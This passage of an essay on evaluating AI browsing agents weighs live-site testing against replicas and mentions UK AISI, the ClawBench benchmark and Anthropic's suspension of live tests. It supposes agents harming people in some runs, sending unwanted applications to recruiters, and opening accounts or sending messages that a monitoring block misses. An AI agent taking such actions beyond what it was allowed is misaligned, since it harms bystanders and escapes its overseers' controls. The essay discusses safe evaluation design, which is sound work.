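The opposing argument is that the same agents will reach the recruiter anyway. Companies already sell agents that order, book and fill in forms, and an ordinary user has no monitor, no log of requests and probably no plan for notifying anyone. If an agent causes harm in 1% of runs, a live test of 300 runs would affect about three people, while a million uses after release would affect about 10,000. UK AISI defends its testing on similar grounds, saying it exists to find such behaviour before more capable systems are widely used.

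That argument works only if the test finds a fault and the developer then fixes it or delays the release. It also supports testing on real pages more than sending real submissions, because many of the difficulties that a replica leaves out, such as bot checks and changing forms, come before the final click. *ClawBench* can record what the agent tries to send without delivering it, so sending the application to an unsuspecting recruiter adds little except a test of what happens afterwards. A replica or a consenting company can provide that test.

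Evaluators could reasonably let agents work on live pages behind a strict block, with a person able to stop the run, and deliver submissions only to recipients who have agreed to receive them. Some risk would remain, because agents can still open accounts and send messages that the block doesn't recognise. Anthropic's suspension makes sense for a company that doesn't yet trust its monitoring to catch such actions. If the suspension lasted for years while the company kept releasing browsing agents, the agents would make more of their first mistakes on live sites while customers were using them.
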